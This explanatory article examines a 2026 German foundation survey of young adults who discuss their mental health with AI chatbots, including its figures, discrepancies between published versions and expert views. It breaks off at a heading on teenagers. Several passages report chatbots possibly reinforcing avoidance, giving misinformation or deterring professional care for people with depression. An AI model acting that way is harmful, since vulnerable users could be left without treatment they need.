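# The 2026 German survey on young adults who discuss their mental health with AI chatbots

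## What the survey asked and what it found

In March 2026 the German Depression Aid and Suicide Prevention Foundation (Stiftung Deutsche Depressionshilfe und Suizidprävention, "the foundation") surveyed 2,500 people in Germany aged 16 to 39 about discussing their mental health with AI chatbots, and it published the results on 28 April. About 65% had ever discussed a psychological problem of their own with a chatbot. Among respondents with a diagnosis of depression, 35% had discussed their depression with one in the past 30 days. Most of these users found the conversations helpful, and about half reported thoughts of self-harm or suicide afterwards.

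The foundation, chaired by the psychiatrist Ulrich Hegerl, aims to improve care for people with depression and reduce suicides in Germany. From Leipzig, it runs a nationwide information line, email advice and an online forum for patients and their relatives, and local alliances in 90 towns and municipalities inform the public about the illness. It works independently of the pharmaceutical industry. It also does its own research at a centre with an academic link to Frankfurt am Main, according to Stiftung Deutsche Depressionshilfe's activity report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024*. The foundation is not neutral on digital help. It offers a free online self-help programme, iFightDepression, which patients use with professional guidance, and it recommended the programme in the press release that announced the chatbot results.

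Depression is an illness that differs from ordinary sadness in how long it lasts and how much it disables. Doctors and psychotherapists diagnose it from symptoms that persist for at least two weeks, chiefly low mood, lack of drive and a loss of joy and interest. *Depression kann jeden treffen*, a leaflet for patients from Stiftung Deutsche Depressionshilfe, also lists poor concentration, changed appetite, guilt, hopelessness, disturbed sleep and suicidal thoughts. Suicidal thoughts are therefore part of the illness itself, which is relevant to the survey's most alarming figure.

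The chatbots in question are general-purpose ones such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. Each runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that produces replies in ordinary language. The same program can draft a letter, explain a tax form or reply to someone who is too worried to sleep. Other chatbots are built specifically for mental health, usually around an established therapy method. In Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Chatbots bieten Risiken für psychisch kranke Menschen* (2026), Phillip Klein of the German psychiatric society DGPPN drew the same distinction between digital programs that teach psychotherapeutic skills, which researchers have studied for many years, and generic models such as ChatGPT or Claude, which were not developed for therapy.

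### How the foundation ran the survey

The online survey included people up to age 39, well past what most people would call youth, although headlines have called the respondents "young". The foundation describes the sample as representative. In online polling, that usually means that a firm took respondents from an online panel of people who had signed up to answer surveys and matched them to the population on traits such as age and sex.

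The results reached the public in four versions that do not fully agree. The first was Stiftung Deutsche Depressionshilfe's press release of 28 April, *Jeder dritte jüngere Mensch mit Depression nutzt KI als Psycho-Coach* (2026; "One in three younger people with depression uses AI as a psycho-coach"). On 3 May the Malaysian newspaper The Star published an article by the German news agency dpa, *Medics concerned as young reach out to AI for mental health advice*. It contains several figures missing from the press release, so dpa evidently had more of the data. The European Alliance Against Depression (EAAD) included a short English version, *One in three younger people with depression uses AI*, in its May newsletter.

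*Large Language Models (LLMs) as mental health coaches* (Czaplicki, Rentzmann et al., 2026) is the scientific account of the survey and describes its groups, method and main results. It is a preprint, a manuscript made public before a journal has accepted it, by Andreas Czaplicki, Lara Rentzmann, Ines Keita and Hegerl. They submitted it on 11 August to *JMIR AI*, a journal on AI in medicine, and open review ran from 3 September to 29 October. As of 25 November, no journal version had appeared.

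The press release, the newsletter and the preprint's abstract don't name the polling firm that did the fieldwork. Stiftung Deutsche Depressionshilfe used the firm Bilendi for its other large survey, *Deutschland-Barometer Depression 2025* (2025), a yearly survey on attitudes to depression. Bilendi questioned 5,196 people aged 18 to 69 online in September 2025, plus 103 aged 16 and 17. The foundation may have used Bilendi again six months later, but this is unconfirmed.

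The missing questionnaire is the more serious gap. None of the four versions reproduces a question or its answer options, so readers have only paraphrases, in two languages and sometimes third-hand. This matters because several of the survey's best-known figures depend on a single word in a question, such as "increased" or "unnecessary", and on whether respondents could answer "partly" or "don't know".

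### Results for all respondents

The main result for the general population, according to Stiftung Deutsche Depressionshilfe, was that 65% of people aged 16 to 39 had at some time talked with one of the big AI chatbots about their own psychological problems, as they would with a trusted friend or a therapist. That is about 1,625 of the 2,500 respondents.

Two parts of this description make the group large. "At some time" includes people who had a single conversation long ago. "Psychological problems" is also broad, since The Star reports that the conversations often concerned stress, grief or heartbreak, none of which implies a diagnosis. The comparison with a friend or therapist narrows the group. Taken strictly, it would exclude someone who had only looked up the symptoms of burnout.

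It is unclear, however, whether respondents saw that comparison. It may have been in the question, or the foundation may have added it when it wrote up the answers. The comparison may be misleading, because dpa also reported that only 26% have longer conversations with the chatbot or talk to it much as they would to a real person. The article does not state the base of that percentage, but the context suggests it is the users. If so, about three-quarters of those who had supposedly confided in a chatbot as in a friend do not talk to it as they would to a person. Both can be true if "friend or therapist" describes how private the subject was and the 26% describes how long and how personal the exchange became. Even then, the 65% is best read as the share who had brought a personal problem to a chatbot at least once, not the share who use one as a therapist.

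About 75% of the respondents who had ever talked to a chatbot about their problems had done so within the past 30 days, or roughly 49% of all respondents. Among people who said they were going through a depressive phase at the time of the survey, 76% had talked to a chatbot about their problems at some point, compared with 65% overall. The size of this subgroup is not public. Respondents judged their own condition, so the subgroup may include people without a diagnosis and leave out people whose depression has lifted.

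ChatGPT was the chatbot used by 77% of respondents, followed by Gemini with 14% and Microsoft Copilot with 4%. These shares add up to 95%, which suggests that respondents named one main chatbot rather than every one they had tried, and leaves 5% for all others. The results therefore concern general-purpose chatbots almost exclusively and provide little information about purpose-built ones, which the phrase "one of the big AI chatbots" may have excluded. The model behind ChatGPT also changes every few months, so two respondents who named it may have used quite different systems.

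### From 2,500 respondents to 143

The foundation's main interest was depression, and for that it narrowed the sample in steps. Czaplicki and colleagues give the head counts:

- 2,500 people answered the survey.
- 537 of them (21.5%) said that a professional had diagnosed them with depression at some time in their lives. They are the diagnosed group.
- 185 of the 537 had talked to a chatbot about their depression in the past 30 days. They are the depression-chat group.
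- 143 of the 185 had also had psychotherapy. They are the therapy-experienced group.

The diagnosed group consists of people who reported a diagnosis of depression, however long ago. It would include a woman of 38 who had one depressive episode at 19, as well as someone who is on sick leave now. In its press release, Stiftung Deutsche Depressionshilfe calls the group "younger people with depression", which most readers will take to mean people who are currently ill. Some of the 537 had presumably been well for years and had no reason to discuss depression with anyone in the month before the survey. The 35% figure therefore probably underestimates the rate among people who are currently depressed, though no published figure shows whether it does.

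Most of the depression-chat group (77%) had already been in psychotherapy when they turned to a chatbot.

The 65% for everyone covers conversations about any psychological problem at any time in the past, while the 35% for the diagnosed group covers only conversations about depression in the past 30 days. The figures therefore don't show that people with a history of depression talk to chatbots about their mental health less than other people do.

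Changing one condition at a time makes the difference disappear. Restricting the 65% to the past 30 days brings it down to the 49% worked out above. For the diagnosed group, Czaplicki and colleagues report in the preprint that 56% of people with diagnosed depression had recently used an LLM for mental health purposes. If "recently" covers the same 30 days, this is about 300 of the 537, which leaves roughly 47% for the rest of the sample. So the diagnosed group used chatbots for their mental health more than others did, by about nine percentage points. The drop from 56% to 35% comes only from the narrower topic. Someone with past depression who asked ChatGPT for help with exam nerves counts towards the 56% but not the 35%.

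According to the foundation, about 10% of the 537 people with a diagnosis, or about 54 people, talk to AI about their illness in longer dialogues, as they would with a person. That is 29% of the 185 who discuss their illness with a chatbot, close to the 26% that dpa gave for longer conversations in general. People with depression who discuss their illness with a chatbot thus seem no more likely to have long exchanges than other users. The term "psycho-coach" in the press release's title fits roughly three in ten of the people the title counts, and the others may have asked only a question or two.

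### What the depression-chat group reported

The table shows why people talked to a chatbot about their depression and how they experienced the conversations. The percentages come from Stiftung Deutsche Depressionshilfe, with a decimal place where Czaplicki and colleagues give one. The press release does not state how many respondents each percentage is based on. According to the preprint, the questions about experiences relate to the 185 users, and the questions about motives probably do too.

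| What users reported | Share | People (approx.) | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Motives** | | | |
| Simply wanting to talk to someone about problems connected with the depression | 56% | 104 | Depression-chat group (185) |
| Hoping to get the illness under control by themselves | 46% | 85 | Depression-chat group (185) |
| Looking for encouragement and reassurance | 41% | 76 | Depression-chat group (185) |
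| Finding out about treatment and therapy | 40% | 74 | Depression-chat group (185) |
| **Good experiences** | | | |
| The chatbot came across as understanding | 92% | 170 | Depression-chat group (185) |
| The chatbot came across as respectful | 89% | 165 | Depression-chat group (185) |
| The conversations were helpful | 85% | 157 | Depression-chat group (185) |
| Felt stronger after the conversation | 75.3% | 139 | Depression-chat group (185) |
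| Felt something like closeness | 65% | 120 | Depression-chat group (185) |
| **Bad experiences and risks** | | | |
| Found it oppressive to be talking to a computer program | 57% | 105 | Depression-chat group (185) |
| Had thoughts of self-harm or suicide afterwards | 52.9% | 98 | Depression-chat group (185) |
| Thought that AI had made a visit to a doctor or psychotherapist unnecessary | 62% | 115 | Depression-chat group (185) |
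| **Comparison with psychotherapy** | | | |
| Experience with AI better or equally good | 65% | 93 | Therapy-experienced group (143) |
| Conversations with the LLM better | 28.7% | 41 | Therapy-experienced group (143) |
| Psychotherapy better | 17.7% | 25 | Therapy-experienced group (143) |

The head counts are approximate partly because some of the preprint's percentages match no whole number of people. The reported share who felt stronger is 75.3%, but 139 of the 185 would be 75.1% and 140 would be 75.7%. Pollsters often give more weight to answers from underrepresented groups, which could explain the mismatch. It could also be that a few people skipped the question. In a group of 185, one person changes a result by about half a percentage point, which is less than the sampling error of several points.

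The percentages for the four motives add up to 183%, so respondents could choose more than one. More than half wanted someone to talk to, which was the most common motive. The fourth, finding out about treatment, was a motive for 40% and is the only one that resembles what people used to do with a search engine.

Many respondents reported both good and bad experiences with the chatbot. Since 92% found it understanding and 57% found it oppressive to talk to a program, at least 49% of the group must have reported both. One respondent, whom EAAD quotes in English, said the chatbot shows understanding because someone programmed it to, and so "There is no one who really understands me." Similarly, 85% called the conversations helpful and 53% reported thoughts of self-harm or suicide afterwards, so at least 38% of the group, or about 70 people, reported both. This is not surprising in an illness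 that can bring on such thoughts with or without a chatbot.

The 62% figure reflects respondents' opinions about whether they still needed a visit, not the number of appointments cancelled. The comparison with psychotherapy is also a judgement, made in hindsight by people whose therapy may have ended years before they last talked to a chatbot.

### Where the published versions disagree

The most consequential numerical mistake is in the preprint's abstract. It reports that 56% of people with diagnosed depression had recently used LLMs for mental health purposes, and that "35% of those" had done so specifically about their depression. Read literally, that means 35% of about 300 recent users, or roughly 105 people. But Czaplicki and colleagues count 185 people, which is 34.5% of all 537 with diagnosed depression. The 35% is therefore a share of the whole diagnosed group, which is how the foundation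 presented it in April and how dpa reported it. Among recent users, the share was about 61%. A reader who multiplied the abstract's two percentages would conclude that only a fifth of the diagnosed group discusses depression with chatbots, when more than a third do.

EAAD's English newsletter overstates the result. EAAD writes that 56% of younger people with depression discuss their condition with ChatGPT or other LLMs, but in the preprint, 56% is the share who use LLMs for any mental health purpose. The headline directly above that sentence gives the correct proportion, one in three. The same sentence describes the exchanges as often long and conversational, while the press release gives a figure of 10%. The newsletter is the easiest version to find for people who don't read German, so the 56% figure is likely to be repeated.

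The versions differ on psychotherapy mainly in what they leave out. The press release gives only the combined result, that 65% of those with experience of therapy rated AI as better or equally good. The newsletter reports that 29% found AI better and 16% found psychotherapy better. The preprint gives the second figure as 17.7%, a difference of two or three people out of 143 that could stem from a later correction or a different weighting. The choice of summary makes a larger difference, because the same answers show both that about two-thirds found AI at least as good as psychotherapy and that fewer than a third found it better. The figures imply that about 36% saw no difference, which makes this the largest group. A further 17% to 19% appear in none of the figures and presumably gave no verdict.

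A discrepancy in wording may matter more than any of these. According to the press release and the newsletter, 53% had *increased* thoughts of self-harm or suicide after using the chatbot. In the preprint's abstract, 52.9% "reported thoughts of self-harm or suicide following the conversations", with no mention of an increase. A man who had had such thoughts every day for months and had them again after using the chatbot would fit only the abstract's description. Without the questionnaire, it is impossible to tell which description respondents agreed to.

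Several of the survey's percentages are identical, so they are easy to confuse when quoted without the group they describe. Three results are 65%, which is the share of all respondents who had ever talked to a chatbot about a psychological problem, the share of the depression-chat group who felt something like closeness, and the share of the therapy-experienced group who rated AI as better than or equal to psychotherapy. Two results are 56%, the share of the diagnosed group who had recently used LLMs for mental health and the share of the depression-chat group who simply wanted to talk to someone. Two more are 75%, one for users active in the past month and one for people who felt stronger after a conversation.

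*Psychotherapie à la KI*, an article on DocCheck, a German website for health professionals, misreports some of the survey's results. It says that about 75% of people with a depression diagnosis feel stronger after talking to AI, but that figure covers only the 185 who had such conversations, about a third of those with a diagnosis. It also merges two separate results, saying that 53% of participants described their conversations as helpful and yet thought more often of self-harm or suicide. In fact, 85% of the 185 found the conversations helpful and 53% reported the thoughts. The overlap could be anywhere between 38% and 53%, and no one has published the exact figure. Because the article calls these people simply participants in a survey of about 2,500, a reader could conclude that more than 1,300 young Germans had reported such thoughts, when only about 98 had.

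dpa made a milder slip of the same kind. The Star has the motives as those of young people in general, with 56% wanting someone to talk to, although they come from the depression-chat group. Why the other 1,400 or more users turn to chatbots is not in any of the published results.

The foundation and the news agency also led with different figures from the same data. The foundation put the 35% in the title and first sentence of its press release and mentioned the 65% only near the end, as an additional finding on the general population. dpa opened with the 65% and mentioned depression further down. The foundation's choice suits its mission and draws attention to the people most at risk, while dpa's suits general readers and describes a habit that is often about everyday trouble. The worrying results, the 53% and the 62%, come from the smaller group alone. Readers who see them a few paragraphs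 after "two-thirds of 16- to 39-year-olds" can easily apply them to the wrong group.

On 24 November, the foundation released this year's edition of its annual survey, which the science news service idw carried as *Deutschland-Barometer Depression* (2026). It reports that more than a third of people with depression now use AI for self-help. This figure is separate from the 35% because it comes from a different sample, 5,323 adults aged 18 to 69 who answered in September, and it concerns what people do to cope with a depressive phase, with no limit to the past 30 days.

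## Three views of what the finding means

Both advocates and critics of chatbots can find support in the March 2026 survey. In the depression-chat group, 85% found the conversations helpful, but 53% had thoughts of self-harm or suicide afterwards. In the German debate, some people regard chatbots as worthwhile support. Others stress that talking to a chatbot is not treatment and may keep ill people from getting any. A third view, held particularly by psychiatrists, is that AI belongs in mental health care, provided that specialists build, test and supervise it for that purpose. Several of the experts hold parts of more than one view, and some of their statements predate the survey or concern AI in general.

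### Chatbots as worthwhile support

The first argument for chatbots is access. ChatGPT and its competitors have free versions, and users need no referral or appointment. In The Star, dpa attributed their appeal to anonymity, availability at any hour and the lack of a wait, which make them the first place many people turn with a personal problem. Without a chatbot, those people may have no help at all at that moment. In the Max Planck Society magazine article *Digital Help Is Coming!*, Meyer-Herrmann (2026) describes a growing shortage of therapy places and long gaps between sessions, which digital tools promise to fill.

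DocCheck made a fuller case for chatbots in the same article that misreported some of the survey's results. It said they answer quickly, are always kind, and can now mirror a user's feelings, put the problems in order and suggest sensible solutions, often with a clarity and patience that an overloaded health system cannot match. For people with depressive symptoms or social insecurity, the article argued, talking to a chatbot can be "enorm hilfreich" (enormously helpful). This is plausible for depression, which saps people's drive, because typing a sentence takes less effort than phoning one practice after another. But trials are needed to find out whether chatbots do help.

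Advocates can also point out that the most common motive in the depression-chat group, at 56%, was to talk to someone. A person who tells a friend about a bad week does not expect a cure, and by that standard it matters a lot that 92% found the chatbot understanding. The argument is even stronger for the many respondents who discussed everyday troubles rather than an illness, but weaker for the 46% of the depression-chat group who hoped to get the illness under control by themselves. They wanted something close to treatment, which a friendly conversation may not provide.

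### Why people confide in a machine

Telling another person about depression is socially risky because the listener may think less of the speaker, pass the story on, or become so worried that the speaker has to comfort them. Most of that risk disappears with a chatbot. Users can break off or change the subject at any time, as DocCheck pointed out, and nobody judges them by their body language or emotional reactions. According to dpa's article, many users said it was easier to open up.

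The psychologist Gale Lucas and colleagues tested this idea in a 2014 experiment, *It's Only a Computer*. Participants answered health-screening questions from an animated interviewer. The researchers led some to believe that the interviewer was fully automated and others that a person was operating it. Those who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of disclosure and made less effort to create a good impression. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. The result suggests that people hold back because they think a person is listening. But it came from a single structured interview, years before ChatGPT existed, and it doesn't show that people benefit from opening up.

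People can also use a diary or a search engine without being judged, so the lack of an audience cannot be the whole explanation. Unlike these, a chatbot answers in a way that resembles conversation. Döveling (2026), in *KI-Chatbots*, an article for a German journal on protecting young people in the media, notes that chatbots can now take part in conversations that depend on context, and that ChatGPT produces coherent answers resembling a person's. Users therefore get a reply much like a friend's without having to confide in a friend.

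Some users go further and treat the program as a companion. *When the chatbot becomes a therapist* (2026), a report on a Berlin seminar of the German psychoanalysts' association DGPT, mentions people who give their chatbots nicknames such as "Uschi". The psychoanalysts discussed what it means to humanise a technical system and whether it could replace psychotherapy.

If people open up to a chatbot because nobody is there, they may also feel the absence of a person, and 57% of the depression-chat group found it oppressive to be talking to a program. Users avoid the reactions of people they know, but their anonymity is limited because the company that runs the chatbot may store what they write. In a US poll that dpa cited, data security was among the main worries about using AI for mental health.

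### A chatbot is not treatment

Hegerl set out the main objection in the press release from Stiftung Deutsche Depressionshilfe. He argued that AI does not replace a professional diagnosis or treatment that follows the medical guidelines, and that hardly anyone has studied whether it relieves depression or what unwanted effects it has.

His example for diagnosis was the laboratory test that rules out an overactive thyroid. Thyroid disorders can cause symptoms that resemble depression, and a doctor can detect them with a blood test. A chatbot has only what the user types to go on, so it might suggest the test but cannot carry it out. This objection applies less to the depression-chat group than to other users, because a professional had already given everyone in that group a diagnosis. It applies most to people who feel low, have never seen a doctor and conclude from a chat that they have depression,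 or that they don't. It also applies to someone who was diagnosed 15 years ago and whose new symptoms have another cause.

Treatment guidelines are recommendations that specialist societies base on research. For depression, they mainly involve psychotherapy, medication or both, depending on its severity. A professional who follows them chooses a treatment, checks whether it works and changes it if it doesn't. Someone who opens ChatGPT on bad evenings has no such treatment plan, even if the individual replies are good.

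Hegerl's last point, that evidence is missing, supports caution but does not show that chatbots are useless or harmful. The foundation has made the subject a priority in its own research. He advised patients to keep seeing family doctors, psychiatrists or psychotherapists, which they can do while also using a chatbot.

The psychiatrist Malek Bajbouj warned dpa about a more specific danger, "pseudo-treatment", in which people who should be looking for professional help remain trapped in systems that are ineffective or even harmful. This can happen even if the chatbot gives no bad answers, when a conversation brings enough relief to remove the pressure to make an appointment while the illness continues. On this reading, the 85% who found the conversations helpful and the 62% who thought AI had made a visit to a doctor or psychotherapist unnecessary could both be describing part of the problem.

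Bajbouj also disputed that a pleasant conversation resembles therapy. Algorithms are programmed for empathy, he said, but lack the critical questioning and guidance that therapy requires. *KI als Therapeut*, a column in the German science magazine Spektrum, drew a similar contrast. It described chatbots as reliable, understanding and non-judgemental, and cognitive behavioural therapy as less comfortable but effective. Its patients test their own beliefs and practise things they have been avoiding, which is often unpleasant. Satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of how well treatment works. That weakens the survey's finding that 65% of the therapy-experienced group rated AI as better than or equal to psychotherapy, though it doesn't prove that a comfortable conversation has no effect on depression.

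### The psychotherapists' chambers

Psychotherapists in Germany belong to regional chambers, which regulate the profession and whose delegates meet at a national assembly, the Deutscher Psychotherapeutentag. In May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT became available, the assembly passed a resolution titled *Keine vorschnelle Einführung von KI-Anwendungen!* ("No hasty introduction of AI applications!"). The delegates declared that AI cannot and must not replace psychotherapists, or diagnose or treat mental illness on its own. They accepted AI only as a supporting technology that qualified professionals always control and monitor.

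The delegates reasoned that AI cannot replace the relationship and empathy that psychotherapy depends on. They also argued that machine learning has no ethical perspective and is optimised only for its effect, which they considered especially dangerous in a technology that influences human behaviour. They said that even the experts who help create a system cannot control how it develops afterwards. They feared that subtle manipulation, and discrimination against behaviour that a system classifies as "not normal", would harm patients and society as a whole.

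The survey complicates the claim about empathy, because most of the depression-chat group felt something like closeness. The delegates could answer that seeming empathetic is different from being empathetic, and the respondent who felt that nobody really understood him or her would agree. Whether the difference affects recovery is an empirical question that the resolution does not settle.

The German Psychological Society (DGPs) was blunter. In its 2022 statement to the German Ethics Council, *KI-basierte Systeme als Ersatz für Psychotherapie?*, the society answered the question of whether AI-based systems can replace psychotherapy with "Ein eindeutiges Nein!" (a clear no). It also asked the council to consider whether existing health apps are AI at all, suggesting that most may simply follow decision trees with predefined if-then rules.

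More recent statements by the chambers deal less directly with chatbots. A month after the foundation published its survey, the chamber for North Rhine-Westphalia passed a resolution, *Psychotherapie in Präsenz sichern* (Psychotherapeutenkammer NRW, 2026), that called in-person therapy the gold standard and digital formats a valuable supplement. The chamber did not accept even video sessions as an equal substitute, so it is unlikely to regard ChatGPT as equivalent to a human therapist, whether in person or by video.

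The same chamber, Psychotherapeutenkammer NRW, had already held a meeting on AI in December 2025. According to its 2026 report, the delegates started from the fact that patients bring their chatbot experiences into therapy, and discussed what this means for therapists' responsibility, professional standards and legal limits. So psychotherapists have to deal with patients' chatbot use whether or not they approve of it.

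The federal chamber (BPtK) was still working out its position when the national assembly met in Travemünde on 8 May 2026, ten days after the survey came out. According to its *48. Deutscher Psychotherapeutentag* (2026), the chamber was drafting recommendations so that it could take part in the public debate on AI in health care. It had already published guidance on AI for office work, *Administrative KI in Ihrer Praxis*, where it accepts that such systems can reduce the workload of practices that introduce them in a controlled and informed way.

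Money was a far bigger topic in Travemünde. Psychotherapists' fees had fallen by 4.5% on 1 April, and the chamber's president, Andrea Benecke, warned that a planned savings law would reduce the number of therapy places. Psychotherapists have a professional interest in claiming that no machine can replace them. That is a reason to check their arguments, but they would have the same interest if the arguments were right.

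### AI built and supervised for care

The psychiatric society DGPPN sees opportunities in AI. It published a position paper on the subject on 3 November 2026, and Peter Zwanzger, the paper's lead author, said that the new techniques could considerably improve care under certain conditions. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Psychiater setzen sich für Standards beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz ein* (2026) reported that the systems must be safe, effective and designed for people with mental illness. In the press release accompanying the paper, *KI in der Psychiatrie* (2026), the society warned that general-purpose chatbots can endanger patients and distinguished them from AI developed specifically for psychiatry.

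Most of the uses Zwanzger described would be tools for the clinic. He said that AI could improve diagnosis by finding patterns in large amounts of data, and that data from smartwatches or other wearable sensors could help detect a crisis or relapse earlier. He also saw many ways for AI to support therapy and help with administration. The society's optimism therefore has little bearing on the practice that the foundation surveyed, in which people turned to general-purpose chatbots on their own.

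Klein, the deputy head of the society's section for digital psychiatry and medical director of the psychiatric clinic at the University of Lübeck, complained of hype at the opening of the society's annual congress on 25 November. According to Deutsches Ärzteblatt, he said that the label "AI" now appears on everything, often on programs that merely follow fixed algorithms. He added that meta-analyses of AI in treatment, which pool the results of many studies, include studies from many years ago. Their averages may mostly reflect older self-help programs. If so, they would not show whether ChatGPT relieves depression or whether a newer purpose-built chatbot works.

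According to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *„Chatbots haben das Risiko, problematische Strategien bei psychisch Kranken zu verstärken“* (2026), Klein told the congress that only about half of people with severe mental illness seek professional help, and argued that digital programs could support some of the others. The risk described in the article's headline is that chatbots reinforce the problematic strategies of people who are mentally ill. For example, someone who avoids other people out of fear might find a chatbot a comfortable way to go on avoiding them.

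Klein considers general-purpose chatbots especially dangerous for people with severe illness, but he also sees many of these people going without help. He proposes offering them better programs. Yet people who never contact a professional are unlikely to receive a program from one, and they already have ChatGPT on their phones. The psychotherapists added to this difficulty in their 2023 resolution by demanding that qualified staff always control any AI used in therapy. A program that reached people outside the health system would have to work, at least at first, without a therapist who knew them.

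Bajbouj shares much of the psychiatric society's hope. He told dpa that AI-based systems have great potential to lower barriers, shorten waits and allow more prevention if they are "evidence-based, human-guided and used in a targeted manner". That would mean showing that a program works, having a professional follow the patient's progress, and choosing the program for a particular problem. Most of the chatbot use in the foundation's survey meets none of these conditions.

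Human guidance might also make chatbots less appealing. If people tell a machine more because no person is listening, as the experiment by Lucas and colleagues suggests, some may become guarded again once they know a therapist reads the conversation. Guidance also takes up professionals' time, which is already scarce. Neither problem rules out supervised AI, but its advocates cannot assume that it would add safety and keep every advantage of an anonymous chatbot.

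### What psychotherapists think of AI

Resolutions show what professional bodies want the public to hear, but individual psychotherapists may think differently. In *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Psychotherapie*, Augustin, Reitz and colleagues (2026) report a survey of 335 psychotherapists from the summer of 2025. Respondents included medical psychotherapists (trained as doctors), psychological psychotherapists (trained as psychologists) and people still in training.

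The medical psychotherapists had more positive attitudes to AI than the other two groups, especially in their intention to use it in future and their belief that it can be good for humanity. Greater confidence in their own AI skills does not explain this, because the three groups did not differ meaningfully in how they rated those skills. Younger participants rated their knowledge of AI and ability to use it more highly than older ones did, and they also tended to view it more favourably.

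The difference between the professions roughly matches the tone of their organisations, as the psychiatrists' society stresses opportunities while the psychotherapists' assembly stresses limits. The match is only approximate because a medical psychotherapist need not be a psychiatrist. A comparison between groups also cannot show whether most psychotherapists favour AI, and someone can favour AI in general but still think patients should avoid ChatGPT. Augustin and colleagues recommend that chambers and associations train their members specifically in the ethical use of AI and consider age when planning courses.

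### Experts who hold parts of several views

Hegerl was sceptical in the German press release but sounded more hopeful in his English statement, which EAAD published in May. There he called the positive effects that most users report "promising", a word missing from the German version. But his advice to patients was stricter in English. He told them not to rely on AI and to consult professionals instead, whereas in German he had only told them to continue seeing professionals.

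In the preprint, Czaplicki and colleagues, including Hegerl, use stronger language, concluding that the "huge potential benefits and risks" of broad, unguided use call for urgent research. According to all three texts, the evidence is missing, but they differ in how much hope they express, perhaps because a patient deciding whether to see a doctor needs different advice from a researcher deciding what to study.

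Researchers at the University of Duisburg-Essen also combine appreciation with warnings. They screened more than 3,100 publications on the mental health harms of chatbots and analysed 119 in detail, according to a press release, idw's *Chatbots für die psychische Gesundheit* (2026). They sorted the risks into five categories:

- direct psychological and psychiatric dangers, for instance in people who are suicidal
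- effects on behaviour and relationships, such as emotional attachment to a chatbot
- effects on thinking and education, such as relying on the chatbot to think
- faulty behaviour by the chatbot itself, such as misinformation
- structural problems such as data protection

The researchers nevertheless described chatbots as easily accessible support in many situations, and said this was why their limits should be examined. One of them, Alexander Bäuerle, is particularly concerned about use by people with severe mental illness or in a crisis, because the line between helping them and reinforcing their problems can blur. A review of this kind collects the harms that other authors have discussed but does not show how often those harms occur.

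### The foundation's interest in its own programme

The press release does not discuss the foundation's own stake in digital help. Stiftung Deutsche Depressionshilfe recommended iFightDepression and approved digital health applications (DiGA), apps that German doctors can prescribe and statutory health insurers pay for. It said both have proved effective in studies and meet strict data protection requirements. iFightDepression is free, so the foundation does not earn money from each new user. But it competes with ChatGPT for the same people, and more users would strengthen the case for the foundation's work.

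There is no sign that this interest distorted the results. The foundation published several figures favourable to its competitors, including the comparison with psychotherapy, and presented the good experiences before the bad ones. The interest matters more for what readers conclude. The published results compare chatbots with psychotherapy but not with iFightDepression, so they cannot show that a chatbot user would do better to switch to the programme. The recommendation is based on separate studies of iFightDepression.

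The alternative, iFightDepression, is also narrower than the press release suggests. EAAD says it is for people with mild to moderate depression. Its professional guidance makes it safer, but also means that someone who wants to talk anonymously at night still has a reason to open ChatGPT.

### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to five questions, four of them about facts and one about policy:

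- How common is the practice? If most of the 65% once asked for advice about stress, they have a new everyday habit. If many hold long conversations about an illness, chatbots already work as informal mental health care.
- Do the conversations relieve depression? Advocates rely on what users report, while Hegerl considers the effect barely studied and the psychiatric society demands systems that are known to work.
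- Do chatbots increase suicidal thoughts? Bajbouj thinks that in the worst case they could, but the survey's 53% cannot settle the matter.
- Do chatbots keep people from professional care? Bajbouj fears that they take the place of treatment, whereas advocates see them as help for people who would otherwise have none.
- Which rules should apply? The psychotherapists' assembly wants a professional in control of any AI used in treatment, and the psychiatric society wants standards for specially developed systems. Neither demand settles what a general-purpose chatbot should do when a user starts to talk about depression.

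## How many young people talk to chatbots about their mental health

The foundation's 65% is among the higher published poll results on this subject. Others range from about a tenth of young people to more than four-fifths, largely because the pollsters asked about different things. Many young adults in Germany clearly bring personal troubles to chatbots, but it is much less certain that a majority have discussed their mental health with one.

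### The closest German comparison

The best check on the 65% is a survey by the polling firm Ipsos, which covered similar ages in the same month and published its questions. Ipsos surveyed 500 people in Germany aged 18 to 75 online on 27 and 28 March (*Jeder vierte Nutzer fühlt sich von KI-Bots besser verstanden als von Mitmenschen*, 2026). It asked whether they had ever used an AI chatbot for personal matters, which it defined as interpersonal problems, conflicts, decisions and advice rather than general information. Among 18- to 34-year-olds, 84% said yes, compared with 57% of all respondents. Of the younger people who said yes, 41% ticked mental health as one of the topics they had raised. The questionnaire gave self-diagnosis, therapy conversations and fears as examples of this topic.

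The 41% is a share of users only. Because 84% were users, that is about 34% of everyone aged 18 to 34, roughly half the foundation's figure.

The list of topics probably explains much of the gap. Ipsos offered separate options for relationships (including heartbreak), family, sexuality and self-improvement, so someone who had asked ChatGPT how to get over a break-up could tick "relationships" and leave "mental health" blank. They would probably have counted in the March 2026 survey, since dpa reported that stress, grief and heartbreak were common subjects there. The foundation's "psychological problems" is therefore narrower than Ipsos's "personal matters" and broader than its "mental health", and the foundation's 65% falls between Ipsos's 84% and 34%. The two surveys are compatible, but the Ipsos result is imprecise. If the sample mirrored the population, it included only about 135 people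 aged 18 to 34, which puts the margin of error on the 34% at about eight points either way.

Respondents also seem to have read Ipsos's definition loosely. It emphasized interpersonal problems, but the younger users' most common topics were physical health (54%) and finances (52%). People in the foundation's survey may have paid as little attention to the comparison with a trusted friend or therapist, if they saw it. Only 21% of Ipsos's users, of all ages, saw chatbots as like a best friend.

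Surveys with similar wording can produce different results. In March 2026, the health insurer Pronova BKK also asked about chatbots and personal matters, in a survey of 3,485 adults that included 2,005 parents of children under 18. Pronova BKK's *KI-Nutzung im privaten Alltag 2026* (2026) reports that 75% had used a chatbot for personal matters and 43% did so regularly. In the Ipsos survey, 57% had used one for this purpose.

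A Forsa poll for the consumer federation vzbv found a far lower share, with more than one in four young AI users turning to chatbots with worries or personal questions, according to *Umfrage* (2026), a report on the news site FinanzNachrichten.de. "Turn to" suggests a habit, whereas Ipsos and the foundation also counted people who had done it once.

### Teenagers and other countries

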